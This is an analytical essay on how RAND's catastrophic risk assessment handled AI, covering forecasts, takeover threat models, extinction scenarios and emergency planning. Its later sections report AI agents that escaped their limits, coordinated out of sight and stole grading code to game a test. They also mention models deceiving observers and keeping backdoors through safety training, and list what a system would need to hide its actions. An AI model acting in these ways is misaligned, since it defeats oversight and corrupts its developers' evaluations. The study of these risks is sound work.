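Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

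| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The other results don't support the conclusion that the experts were right about catastrophe as well. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts were even more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple forecast of no change. The institute also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

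The AI results are a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates somewhat, since those estimates were low partly because the superforecasters expected slow progress. Their own answers suggest how large the increase should be, because assuming AGI by 2070 roughly quadrupled their estimate of extinction by 2100, to 1 percent. That is still well below what the experts gave without that assumption. The superforecasters' error about how fast AI would improve doesn't show that they misjudged whether it would kill people.

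Newer forecasts show superforecasters and experts converging on AI's importance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a separate panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale for technologies, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity an 8. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average among superforecasters who answered both times rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and among experts from 7.86 to 8.06. The question was about the size of the impact, good or bad. Nearly 70 percent of the superforecasters expected AI to benefit the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of the experts, so the superforecasters' higher ratings don't indicate that they now expect a catastrophe.

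### What happens if one uses the numbers

A simple calculation, which is not RAND's, illustrates what RAND avoided by leaving probabilities out. It multiplies the chance of each event by an assumed number of deaths in a world of 8 billion people, then spreads the result evenly over the years. The rates for asteroids and supervolcanoes come from Willis and colleagues. The other probabilities come from the 2022 tournament, so their results are spread over the 28 years from then until 2050.

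| Event | Chance | Assumed deaths | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact by a 3-kilometer asteroid or comet | Once in 10 million years | 8 billion | 800 |
| Supereruption | 6.7 in 100,000 each year | 800 million | About 54,000 |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.73% by 2050 | 800 million | About 210,000 |
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 1.83% by 2050 | 800 million | About 520,000 |
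| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 5% by 2050 | 800 million | About 1.4 million |

A 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 800 million people means 40 million expected deaths, or about 1.4 million a year over 28 years. AI ranks first by expected deaths if the experts' estimate is used, but below nuclear war and still well above the natural hazards if the superforecasters' estimate is used.

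The table is less reliable than it looks. The rate for supereruptions is based on a geologic record with 47 known cases, while the experts' figure for AI is based on the opinions of 30 people about something that has never happened. Which hazard comes first depends on the AI figure, the least supported in the table, and this is the best argument for RAND's decision to leave such figures out.

The assumed death tolls are also uncertain. A supereruption might not kill a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters gave only a 0.015 percent chance that natural hazards other than disease would kill that many people by 2050, which is less than a tenth of the chance of a supereruption in that time at RAND's rate. The assumed toll for AI may be too low, because a tenth of humanity is the minimum that counted as a catastrophe. Including the experts' 1.1 percent chance of extinction would roughly triple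 their total, to more than 4 million deaths a year.

Still, spending decisions imply a probability estimate. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, similarly argued that people who make decisions about complicated subjects already rely on forecasts, their own or other people's. He added that without a reference set of probabilities, it is much harder to discuss why people disagree about policy.

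Officials also may not need a precise probability to rank AI against supereruptions. Given the same death toll, AI ranks higher if its chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050 is above about 0.19 percent. Every group in the tournament gave a higher figure than that. Even the superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, and who tended to be the least worried, gave 0.46 percent. A skeptic who rejects all these forecasts would still need a reason to think the true figure is below 0.19 percent, and calling it "deeply uncertain" isn't one. RAND had good grounds for not inventing a probability, but much weaker grounds for not telling officials how low it would have to be for AI to rank below supereruptions.

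Agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe would not settle how much to spend on preventing it. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, they gave the largest share to AI. In the survey after the tournament, they put nuclear weapons first when asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on these risks. The institute suggests they probably saw AI as more neglected, so a little more money would do more good there.

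## Why did it set aside loss of control for 30 years, and does that hold?

Kalra and Lathrop set aside an AI takeover because they saw "no compelling evidence" that one could happen in the next 30 years. That was a defensible description of what researchers had published by early 2024, but a weak reason to expect no takeover before 2054. Neither of the sources they cited for it is about when people might lose control of AI. AI has since become far more capable, and in one 2026 incident hundreds of AI agents broke through limits their developer had set. But nobody has shown in much detail how a system that escaped control would cause a global catastrophe, so part of their skepticism is still justified.

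### The argument in two paragraphs

The discussion of "global human disempowerment" in the assessment by Willis and colleagues is only two paragraphs long. In the first, Kalra and Lathrop give the case for worrying. They write that the worry comes from "several imagined futures," but they describe only one:

1. People build a superintelligent AI system, or a system improves itself further than they intended.
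2. People can no longer observe, understand or resist what it does.
3. The system has goals that harm people, and it pursues them by taking power and resources away from people.
4. Its intelligence and independence make it very hard to control.

RAND's Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who joked in 1970 that if people were lucky, the computers "might decide to keep us as pets."

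Kalra and Lathrop see no compelling evidence that people could lose control of AI in the next 30 years. Even if people did, they find it unclear what the AI would do that would count as a catastrophe. Over a longer period, such as 100 years, they think the likelihood is unknowable, because nobody can predict how technology will develop or how people will use it. They call loss-of-control scenarios "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles" and contrast them with concerns based on evidence.

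The Act set the 30-year cutoff, which isn't based on anything known about AI. If technology is unpredictable over 100 years, it is probably not very predictable over 30 either. In 1994, 30 years before RAND published the assessment, no computer had beaten a reigning world chess champion in a match, and by 2024 chatbots were passing professional exams.

Kalra and Lathrop also leave open how quickly AI will improve, which a 30-year forecast would depend on. Earlier in the chapter, they report that some researchers expect small increases in computing power and data to bring tremendous gains, while others expect diminishing returns or a shortage of inputs. New methods might also keep progress going, particularly if AI can improve itself. They don't say which view they find more likely, so it is hard to see how they could be confident about 2054.

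Kalra and Lathrop's question about consequences fits badly with the rest of the assessment. The worst level on its scale for reduced human capability is a complete loss of capabilities such as control over one's surroundings. A permanent, worldwide loss of control to AI would seem to belong at that level whatever the AI did next. Yet they write as if losing control would lead to catastrophe only through some further act.

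Willis and colleagues' remark about philosophical circles was out of date when they made it. On the next page they mention the May 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI experts and public figures called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In the final chapter they write that there is "serious debate" about how, whether and when AGI might threaten people, and they include unaligned AGI, meaning AGI whose goals conflict with people's, on their chart of global risks.

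Computer scientists had also made the case in print. A year before the assessment came out, Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) released a preprint of *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, the *Science* article that warned of losing control. One of them, Jan Brauner, listed RAND as an affiliation. The AI chapter cites neither version. The article doesn't report an experiment, so it would not have counted as compelling evidence, but its warning came from people who build and study AI systems.

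Elsewhere in the AI chapter, Kalra and Lathrop warn of a less exotic danger, that a misbehaving AI system might be difficult to shut down. They compare it to the computer worms described in a 1989 paper, which disguised themselves and copied themselves faster than people could delete them. The worms got out of control even though they weren't intelligent. Kalra and Lathrop don't return to this comparison when they discuss takeover, where they consider only a superintelligence.

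### The two sources in the footnote

The sentence about 30 years cites two sources in a footnote, one of which is a January 2024 *Nature* news article by Mariana Lenharo, "AI Consciousness: Scientists Say We Urgently Need Answers." Consciousness is a different subject from loss of control. A system can be very good at achieving the goal it was built for, as a chess program is, whether or not it has any experiences. Perhaps Kalra and Lathrop assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious before it could want power, but they don't say so, and nothing in their four-step argument requires it.

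The other citation is more relevant but still doesn't support the claim. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo examined reports that language models suddenly gain abilities as they get bigger. Researchers had called these abilities "emergent" because small models seemed to lack them entirely and nobody could predict the size at which they would appear. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

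Addition problems illustrate their explanation. Suppose a model adds two numbers whose sum has five digits, and it has the same chance, p, of getting each digit right. If a researcher gives credit only when all five digits are right, the expected score is roughly p⁵. If the researcher counts wrong digits instead, the expected number is 5 × (1 − p). The table shows how differently the two methods measure the same improvement.

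| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

Under the all-or-nothing method, a model that gets half its digits right looks as if it can't add. The ability then seems to appear quickly, although the model has been improving steadily. The calculation assumes that errors in different digits are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true, but they found that the calculation matched the published jumps well.

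They tested the idea by having the GPT-3 family of models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The sudden jumps disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of marking each answer all-or-nothing. When they kept all-or-nothing marking but asked many more questions, even the smaller models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92 percent of the claims of emergence involved two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable scoring method.

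This is good evidence on a narrower safety question, whether the next, larger model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning. If abilities grow smoothly, developers have a better chance of noticing a dangerous one early. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer suggested that his results could perhaps put the concern about sudden dangerous skills to rest, which may be why Kalra and Lathrop cited the paper.

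But smooth improvement can still be fast, and the paper contains no estimate of how capable AI will be in 5 or 30 years. In the model that Schaeffer and colleagues use, performance keeps improving as models grow, which gives little reason to expect AI to stay weak. They also say they are not claiming that large language models "cannot display emergent abilities," only that some reported cases appear to be mirages.

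All-or-nothing scoring may also suit some dangerous tasks. Suppose a plan has 50 steps and fails if any one of them fails. An AI system that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time will complete the plan about once in 200 attempts. At 99 percent per step, it will succeed about 60 percent of the time. Gradual improvement at each step can therefore make a nearly harmless system dangerous.

### Little evidence is not evidence against

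"No compelling evidence" is a much stronger reason to doubt a danger if researchers looked in places where a real danger would have shown up than if there was not yet anywhere to look.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst starts out giving a 10 percent chance that a takeover could happen by 2054, and assumes that if it couldn't, there would be no compelling evidence for it. If a real danger had a 95 percent chance of producing compelling evidence by 2024, finding none should reduce the estimate to about 0.6 percent. If that chance was only 20 percent, the estimate should fall only to about 8 percent.

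The lower of these chances seems closer to the truth. The systems that might take over in the 2040s did not exist in 2024, so the most anyone could have expected to see then was early signs in weaker systems. The AI chapter already described some of these signs, though nothing near a takeover. The robot hand learned to fool its observer, and the bad behavior of the *Sleeper Agents* models survived safety training.

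Kalra and Lathrop also held takeover to a stricter standard than other dangers. No AI system has started a nuclear war or caused a pandemic either, yet they discuss both at length by reasoning through how each could happen. They had some grounds for treating takeover differently, because the nuclear and biological scenarios need only existing or near-term technology, while their takeover scenario needs a superintelligence. But they don't make this argument, which depends on how soon superintelligence might arrive.

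Kalra and Lathrop's reference list contains a better argument for optimism. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI agents built on language models are easier to keep aligned than older designs, because people can state the agents' goals in ordinary language and read their plans. This would make loss of control less likely, and critics can test the claim as agents improve. Kalra and Lathrop cite the paper only when explaining the two ways AI can amplify catastrophic risk.

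### RAND's own study of extinction

About six months after the assessment, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Lathrop and Moon had both worked on the assessment, Moon as a coauthor of its nuclear chapter. The team took up almost exactly the question Kalra and Lathrop had left unanswered, which was what an AI system would actually have to do.

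In the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer (2025) explained that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. People seemed too adaptable, numerous and spread out for AI to kill them all. The team then tried to disprove this hypothesis with three scenarios.

**Nuclear war.** Vermeer and colleagues judged that even if an AI system set off all the world's nuclear warheads, which number more than 12,000, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and climate cooling.

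An engineered pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, enough to repopulate the planet. A combination of pathogens might come closer to killing everyone, but the AI system would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

An AI system could try to cause extinction by deliberately heating the planet with industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. Ordinary climate change probably wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move toward the poles, but a few hundred million tons of these gases might make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The AI system would have to get them produced without anyone stopping it.

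ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarized the study as finding that nuclear war and climate change are unlikely to cause extinction and that pandemics are a bigger threat. That is right about ordinary warming, but it leaves out the industrial gases, the most surprising part of the study.

The team concluded that causing extinction would be extremely hard, but they could not rule it out. None of the scenarios could happen by accident. According to Vermeer, an AI system would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it. He thought it plausible that someone could build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

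Vermeer and colleagues improved on the 2024 passage by describing specific actions and calculating what they would require, so other researchers can dispute the calculations. Their study doesn't contradict the claim about 30 years, because they asked whether extinction was feasible, not when it might happen.

It is also much less reassuring about catastrophe than about extinction. A disease that killed all but 800,000 people would be by far the worst event in human history, and the survival of a few isolated communities barely matters under the Act's definition of a global catastrophe. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) noted that AI could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

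In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, disputes the study's starting point and argues that control matters more than weapons. An AI system already in control could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build a weapon under a false pretext. The RAND team's survivors escape because they are remote or isolate themselves in time, but neither would help much against an AI that had centuries to find them.

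I think this is right as far as it goes, but it assumes the hardest part.

The Observatory's examples begin after an AI system has come to rule the world. Such a system could certainly do terrible things, but how it would come to rule is an open question.

### What AI agents did in July 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February 2026 that existing AI systems lacked the abilities needed for people to lose control of them. It also warned that the systems were improving at relevant skills, such as working on their own for long periods. Its position was close to Kalra and Lathrop's, but it warned about the trend instead of setting a 30-year horizon.

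Five months later, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

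The agents attacked another company's computers, apparently just to find out how a test worked. That modest aim makes the incident more relevant to the argument about takeover, because it is a small version of what people who worry about loss of control usually expect. They expect an AI system to pursue an ordinary goal, without hating anyone, and to gain access and resources along the way because these are useful.

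The incident still falls far short of what Vermeer and colleagues thought an extinction attempt would need.

| What an AI system would need | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| The goal of causing extinction | The agents seemed to want information about scoring |
| Control over key physical systems | They broke into computers, not weapons or factories |
| The ability to win people's help and hide its actions | They coordinated without authorization, but mostly with one another |
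| The ability to keep running without people | They depended on computers that people owned and maintained |

The incident weakens the claim that loss of control is only a thought exercise, because a developer temporarily failed to keep hundreds of its own agents within the limits it had set. A skeptic can still reasonably argue that even serious misbehavior during a test is not a route to global catastrophe, since people found out what the agents had done and could investigate it.

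### When AI might surpass experts

Kalra and Lathrop's version of the argument begins with an AI system far more capable than people. Forecasters disagree about when such a system will exist, but many of their dates fall well before 2054, the end of the assessment's 30-year period.

The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Until then, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only even odds that such AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research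 at one laboratory, which is a thin basis for such a large change. The group may have to revise its forecasts again, given how quickly they have changed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was much more cautious. In April and May 2026, it forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly nonphysical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates still fall within RAND's 30 years, but about half of each group expected a later date, and the assumption leaves out anyone who thinks it won't happen this century.

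Neither forecast is about takeover, and AI could outperform every lawyer and programmer while people could still switch it off. But anyone who dismisses takeover before 2054 can no longer rely on AI staying below human ability until then. They need to argue that people will keep control of systems more capable than they are, and Kalra and Lathrop did not argue this.

### What would such a system actually do?

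Kalra and Lathrop's best point is still their question about what a supercapable AI system would do. Many accounts of AI takeover move quickly from a very intelligent machine to a powerless humanity. In the philosophy paper *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) asks what it means for AI to gain power and for people to lose it, and which factual claims must be true for the first to lead to the second.

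An AI system can have a good deal of power without disempowering people. A bank might let one make all its lending decisions, but the bank's directors are not disempowered if they can see what the system is doing and take the decisions back. They lose control only if they can't tell that something is wrong, can't operate without the system, or can't make it stop. Global disempowerment would require similar losses of control in governments, armies and companies in many countries, with nobody anywhere able to reverse them. Intelligence might help an AI system achieve this, but it would still need computers, electricity and people or robots to carry out its instructions.

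There may also be no single action to look for. Chin notes that some researchers divide existential risk from AI into a decisive kind, which comes from one overwhelming event, and an accumulative kind, in which smaller harms build up. Boudreaux's "slow-moving catastrophe," from RAND's 2024 newsletter, would be accumulative. People might hand over one decision after another to AI, each for a sensible reason, and eventually find that they could not take them back.

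## What did the assessment recommend on AI, and what followed?

Willis and colleagues recommended more research on AI, more international discussion of it, and exercises in which officials practice responding to imagined crises. They listed a pause in AI development as an option but did not recommend one. They offered nothing on how society could recover from an AI catastrophe, although the Act's next step was a strategy for looking after civilians after a catastrophe. RAND and others have since done a good deal of work on AI emergencies, but there is no public sign that the government has written the strategy or held the exercise to test it.

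### Measures to prevent harm

Kalra and Lathrop sorted the possible measures into Granger Morgan's four ways to manage a hazard. For AI, they listed measures under only two.

| Way to manage the hazard | Kalra and Lathrop's measures for AI |
|---|---|
| Make a catastrophe less likely | Develop safe, secure and trustworthy systems; pause AI development until safety protocols exist |
| Interrupt the process that leads to harm | Assess the risk in each setting; keep people overseeing AI decisions in high-risk areas; monitor systems after release; keep the ability to change a system or go back to an earlier version |
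| Make the harm less severe | No separate measures |
| Respond and recover | "Not applicable" |

They may have intended the oversight measures to limit severity too, because people who catch a fault early can stop it before it does much damage.

They use "safe development" to mean building systems with the qualities listed in the AI risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US standards agency, including reliability, security, transparency and fairness. A developer could accept all these aims and still not know whether its next model would help someone make a weapon. Kalra and Lathrop acknowledge that putting the aims into practice takes both technical work and governance. They mention possible controls on the specialized chips that large AI systems need, and standards that someone would have to set and verify.

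They also doubt that commercial incentives favor safety. They quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin on software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. A prisoner could serve years too long because of a mistake in a complicated risk score, while the company that built the software loses nothing and profits from its complexity. The gap between the harm done and the company's loss is much larger in a catastrophe, because a company can lose no more than it owns.

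Most of the other measures depend on people noticing a problem in time. Kalra and Lathrop write that how to monitor AI after release and detect poor performance is an open question. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can easily go back to an earlier version. Going back is much harder if the developer has published the model for anyone to download, or if a power company has laid off the staff who used to do the work. Kalra and Lathrop warn that once a system is in use "the cat is out of the bag." Developers and users would therefore have to plan before release how they would go back.

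The assessment is inconsistent about whether engineers can do anything now to reduce AI risk. In the AI chapter, Kalra and Lathrop refer to "countless technical mitigations," from ordinary cybersecurity to new methods of training and testing. In the final chapter, Willis and colleagues write that technical and logistical options exist for every hazard except AI. Perhaps they regard the new methods as research that is not ready to use, but ordinary cybersecurity is already available. An official who read only the final chapter would conclude that policy and research were the only tools available for AI.

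### A pause as an option

The table entry on a pause covers "AI development" in general. In the text, Kalra and Lathrop describe a narrower pause, on training more powerful AI, and attribute the idea to "many" people who consider the danger too great and the safeguards too weak. Their source is an open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Taken literally, the pause in the table would also stop a hospital from improving its software for reading scans, which the letter's pause would allow.

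Kalra and Lathrop don't specify which safety protocols would end the pause, who would enforce it, or what would happen if some countries didn't comply. The case for a pause depends heavily on these details, because a pause that everyone observed would give safety research time to catch up, which is the purpose they give, but careless developers might take the lead if only careful ones paused. Willis and colleagues also warn that precautions can create risks by interfering with useful activities, and they expect AI to help with vaccines and asteroid detection.

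RAND neither called for a pause nor rejected one. Its five final recommendations do not include a pause, and the team never compared the idea with the alternatives.

### The evidence chart

In the final chapter, Willis and colleagues use a chart to match hazards to strategies. Hazards with regional effects are on the left and those with global effects are on the right. The vertical axis shows the quality of the evidence, with the best evidence at the bottom. The team placed the hazards by judgment, not calculation.

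AI appears on the chart twice, as "AI's effects on existing risks" and as "Unaligned AGI." In their discussion, Willis and colleagues place risks from AI at the top of the chart, where evidence is poor, and risks from AGI on the global side. Unaligned AGI therefore belongs in the most difficult corner. They recommend a different strategy for each part of the chart.

| Part of the chart | Examples | Strategy |
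|---|---|---|
| Good evidence, regional effects | Small asteroids, the local effects of an eruption, stronger hurricanes | Use existing disaster plans, and test them |
| Good evidence, global effects | Larger asteroids, the worldwide effects of an eruption, pandemics | Plan together with other countries |
| Poor evidence | AI, extreme climate change, deliberate pandemics | Imagine many scenarios, run games and exercises, and choose measures that work in most of them |
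| Global effects, whatever the evidence | AGI development, nuclear war | Use treaties, international bodies and shared monitoring |

Separating AGI from AI's effects on other hazards was sensible, because researchers can already study how AI helps hackers but can't yet study an AGI. However, the recommended strategies mostly treat "risks from AI" as a single item, so the distinction has little practical effect. Because the evidence on AI changes quickly, a chart drawn today would probably place AI's effects on existing risks closer to the better-evidenced end, at least for cyberattacks, and the matching strategy would then include more ordinary planning.

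The chart shows what kind of work is possible for each hazard. It has no axis for likelihood, severity or timing, so it can't show which hazard deserves attention first. Officials could easily misread it as a guide to priorities and put off a poorly understood hazard because they don't yet know how to plan for it. Willis and colleagues don't advise this, and they write that the more difficult parts of the chart will require "significant innovation" in responses, methods and institutions.

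### The five recommendations

Willis and colleagues addressed their recommendations to the United States and other countries:

1. Use comprehensive risk assessments in managing catastrophic risk. For AI, this means considering disempowerment and social breakdown as well as deaths.
2. Fund a coordinated federal research agenda. Research on AI safety and security could guide both developers and regulators, though the team expects some uncertainty to remain whatever anyone spends.
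3. Write plans and strategies for hazards with adequate evidence. This leaves AI out for now.
4. Expand international dialogue and collaboration. The team names AGI development as one of the subjects, and wants countries to share warnings of new threats.
5. Adapt planning to uncertainty that research can't remove. The team names AI here too, and suggests scenarios, games and exercises that include policymakers.

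None of these recommendations is aimed at the companies that build AI, and none would require them to test a model, report an accident or hold back a release, although Kalra and Lathrop had discussed such rules. This is partly because Congress had asked for an assessment of risk, and Willis and colleagues regarded managing it as a later task. Still, most of the advice is so general that it could have followed from almost any finding about AI.

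The recommendation to plan where evidence is adequate is also hard to reconcile with the one about persistent uncertainty. Presumably the team wanted detailed plans for well-understood hazards and looser preparation for the rest. That is reasonable for a slow-moving hazard, because evidence can accumulate while planners wait. But with AI, planners might not have adequate evidence about a particular kind of catastrophe until it happens.

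### Is recovery "not applicable"?

Kalra and Lathrop explain that AI could cause catastrophe in so many undefined ways that reviewing how society might recover would be impractical, "if not infeasible." Their reasoning is sound, because nobody can list in advance what an AI catastrophe would damage.

But this reasoning conflicts with their main thesis, that AI chiefly amplifies known dangers. If an AI system wrongly reported a missile attack and a leader retaliated, survivors would need the same help as after any other nuclear war, for which the assessment lists stockpiles of food and medical supplies and arrangements to keep the government running. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, doctors would need vaccines and drugs quickly, and the assessment lists faster development of both. The table does include recovery measures for most of the catastrophes Kalra and Lathrop describe, but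 in other columns.

Willis and colleagues come close to this conclusion. In the final chapter, they write that social resilience, government capacity and civil defense would help with "many—possibly all" of the risks. They are also more generous to other speculative ideas. For supervolcanoes, they list untested proposals to contain erupted material with "stratospheric tents or sky bots."

"Not applicable" is easier to defend for a permanent loss of control, which by definition people could not recover from. But that is only one possible outcome, and Kalra and Lathrop applied "not applicable" to AI as a whole.

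Other researchers took uncertainty as a reason to prepare. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the federal government, appeared three months before the assessment. It drew on counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing. Loss of control was one of its three scenarios. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) similarly argued that uncertainty about AI scenarios calls for better-informed policymakers and "speedy response."

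The Department of Homeland Security already had a way to plan for a crisis without knowing its cause. In the OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*, a department official interviewed in September 2024 described three kinds of plan. Some cover a specific risk. Some assume a condition, such as a major power outage, without specifying the cause. Others cover any incident that requires a large mobilization.

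The strategy that Congress ordered mainly addresses failed infrastructure, so its planners don't have to know whether a volcanic eruption or a cyberattack caused the failure. FEMA could therefore have written most of the strategy without the AI chapter.

A general plan would still miss some problems specific to AI. If a hostile system were still running, engineers might restore the power and then lose it again. Emergency managers might be unable to trust their own computers, or a message that seemed to come from the governor. Someone would have to decide whether to disconnect a data center that hospitals also used. Planners needed advice on questions like these, but Kalra and Lathrop had none to offer.

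### Later work on AI emergencies

RAND began to fill the gap the following year. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) treated loss of control as an emergency that governments and companies could prepare for. Among other measures, they advised governments to strengthen the security around model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere, so stronger security would make it harder for a thief, or perhaps the model itself, to put a copy beyond the developer's reach. The researchers also wanted developers to build stronger safety cultures and make systems secure from the design stage. These measures are closer to prevention than to recovery, but they belong in an emergency plan because a developer can't shut down copies it doesn't control.

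*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a way to organize the outcomes that Kalra and Lathrop had found too undefined to plan for. It divides catastrophic incidents by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible." In the first case, people might have to shut down computers that banks and hospitals depend on, and a plan could settle in advance who makes that decision and how essential services continue. In the second, no later response would restore control, so Gruetzemacher calls for immediate investment in resilience to reduce an AI system's attack surface, meaning the points at which it could break into or disrupt other systems.

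This division partly supports Kalra and Lathrop, because recovery is impossible if control is permanently lost. It also shows that they overlooked how preparation can limit the severity of such an incident. But Gruetzemacher's framework is conceptual, and responders may not know during a crisis which kind of case they face.

A Chinese national emergency plan from February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The paper infers that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. That is plausible, but listing a risk is weak evidence of preparing for it. The paper's definition of an AI catastrophe also includes events on the scale of a major natural disaster, which are far smaller than the global catastrophes RAND assessed.

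#### Games about AGI

RAND has done more to follow its own advice about games than its other recommendations. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and had to recommend a US response to an AI emergency. Benjamin Boudreaux also worked on the assessment, and Michael Vermeer, who helped write the exercise, led RAND's study of extinction.

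RAND held a second set of 26 games, on economic and social disruption, between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. Sytsma and colleagues (2026), also under the title *Infinite Potential*, reported that players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. The researchers concluded that the disruption "could outpace every tool the government currently has to respond."

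Games of this kind can't show how likely a crisis is, because the scenario assumes it happens. They are better at exposing decisions nobody is ready to make. The results are also evidence against "not applicable," because unemployment benefits, retraining and other support for displaced workers are ways of recovering. Governments can prepare them before knowing exactly which jobs will be lost.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND publication, goes further and treats resilience as a core part of national AI strategy. Jackson expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as AI agents spread through the economy. If so, a country would need to absorb frequent failures, not just prepare for a single catastrophe, and the experience might help it survive a large one. But frequent small failures might make people complacent, and they might not resemble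 the large one.

#### Which laws might work?

The assessment lists ways to reduce AI risk without ranking them. Romanosky and colleagues came closer to a ranking with a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers. In January and February 2025, 24 US experts on AI technology and policy completed three rounds on 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The experts considered most categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and by the end they became more skeptical that most were feasible.

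The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors were the least promising. The experts thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years. The researchers suggested well-designed disclosure programs and "safe harbors," which protect people who look for flaws from legal trouble.

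These results are discouraging for anyone who hoped the government would impose a pause. But judging feasibility partly means predicting politics, and the experts made their predictions in the first weeks of a new administration, more than a year before RAND published the study. A politically unlikely measure could still work well if Congress passed it. The preference for voluntary standards also leaves Rudin's problem unsolved, because the companies with the strongest incentive to cut corners are the least likely to volunteer.

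#### Recognizing a catastrophe early

In November 2026, HSOAC, the center that had produced the assessment, published guidance to help emergency managers tell a catastrophe from an ordinary disaster and recognize sooner that an event could become catastrophic. *What Makes Catastrophic Incidents Different* (Roberts and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight factors and suggests questions that managers can ask before and during an incident. It describes catastrophic incidents as generally more severe, more widespread and longer-lasting than others.

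RAND's summary of the guidance does not mention AI. The questions might still be useful if an AI-assisted attack cut off power and water, because a manager can judge how far an outage has spread without knowing who caused it. They would be much less useful for a gradual loss of control over AI, which might never look like an emergency.

### Who would respond?

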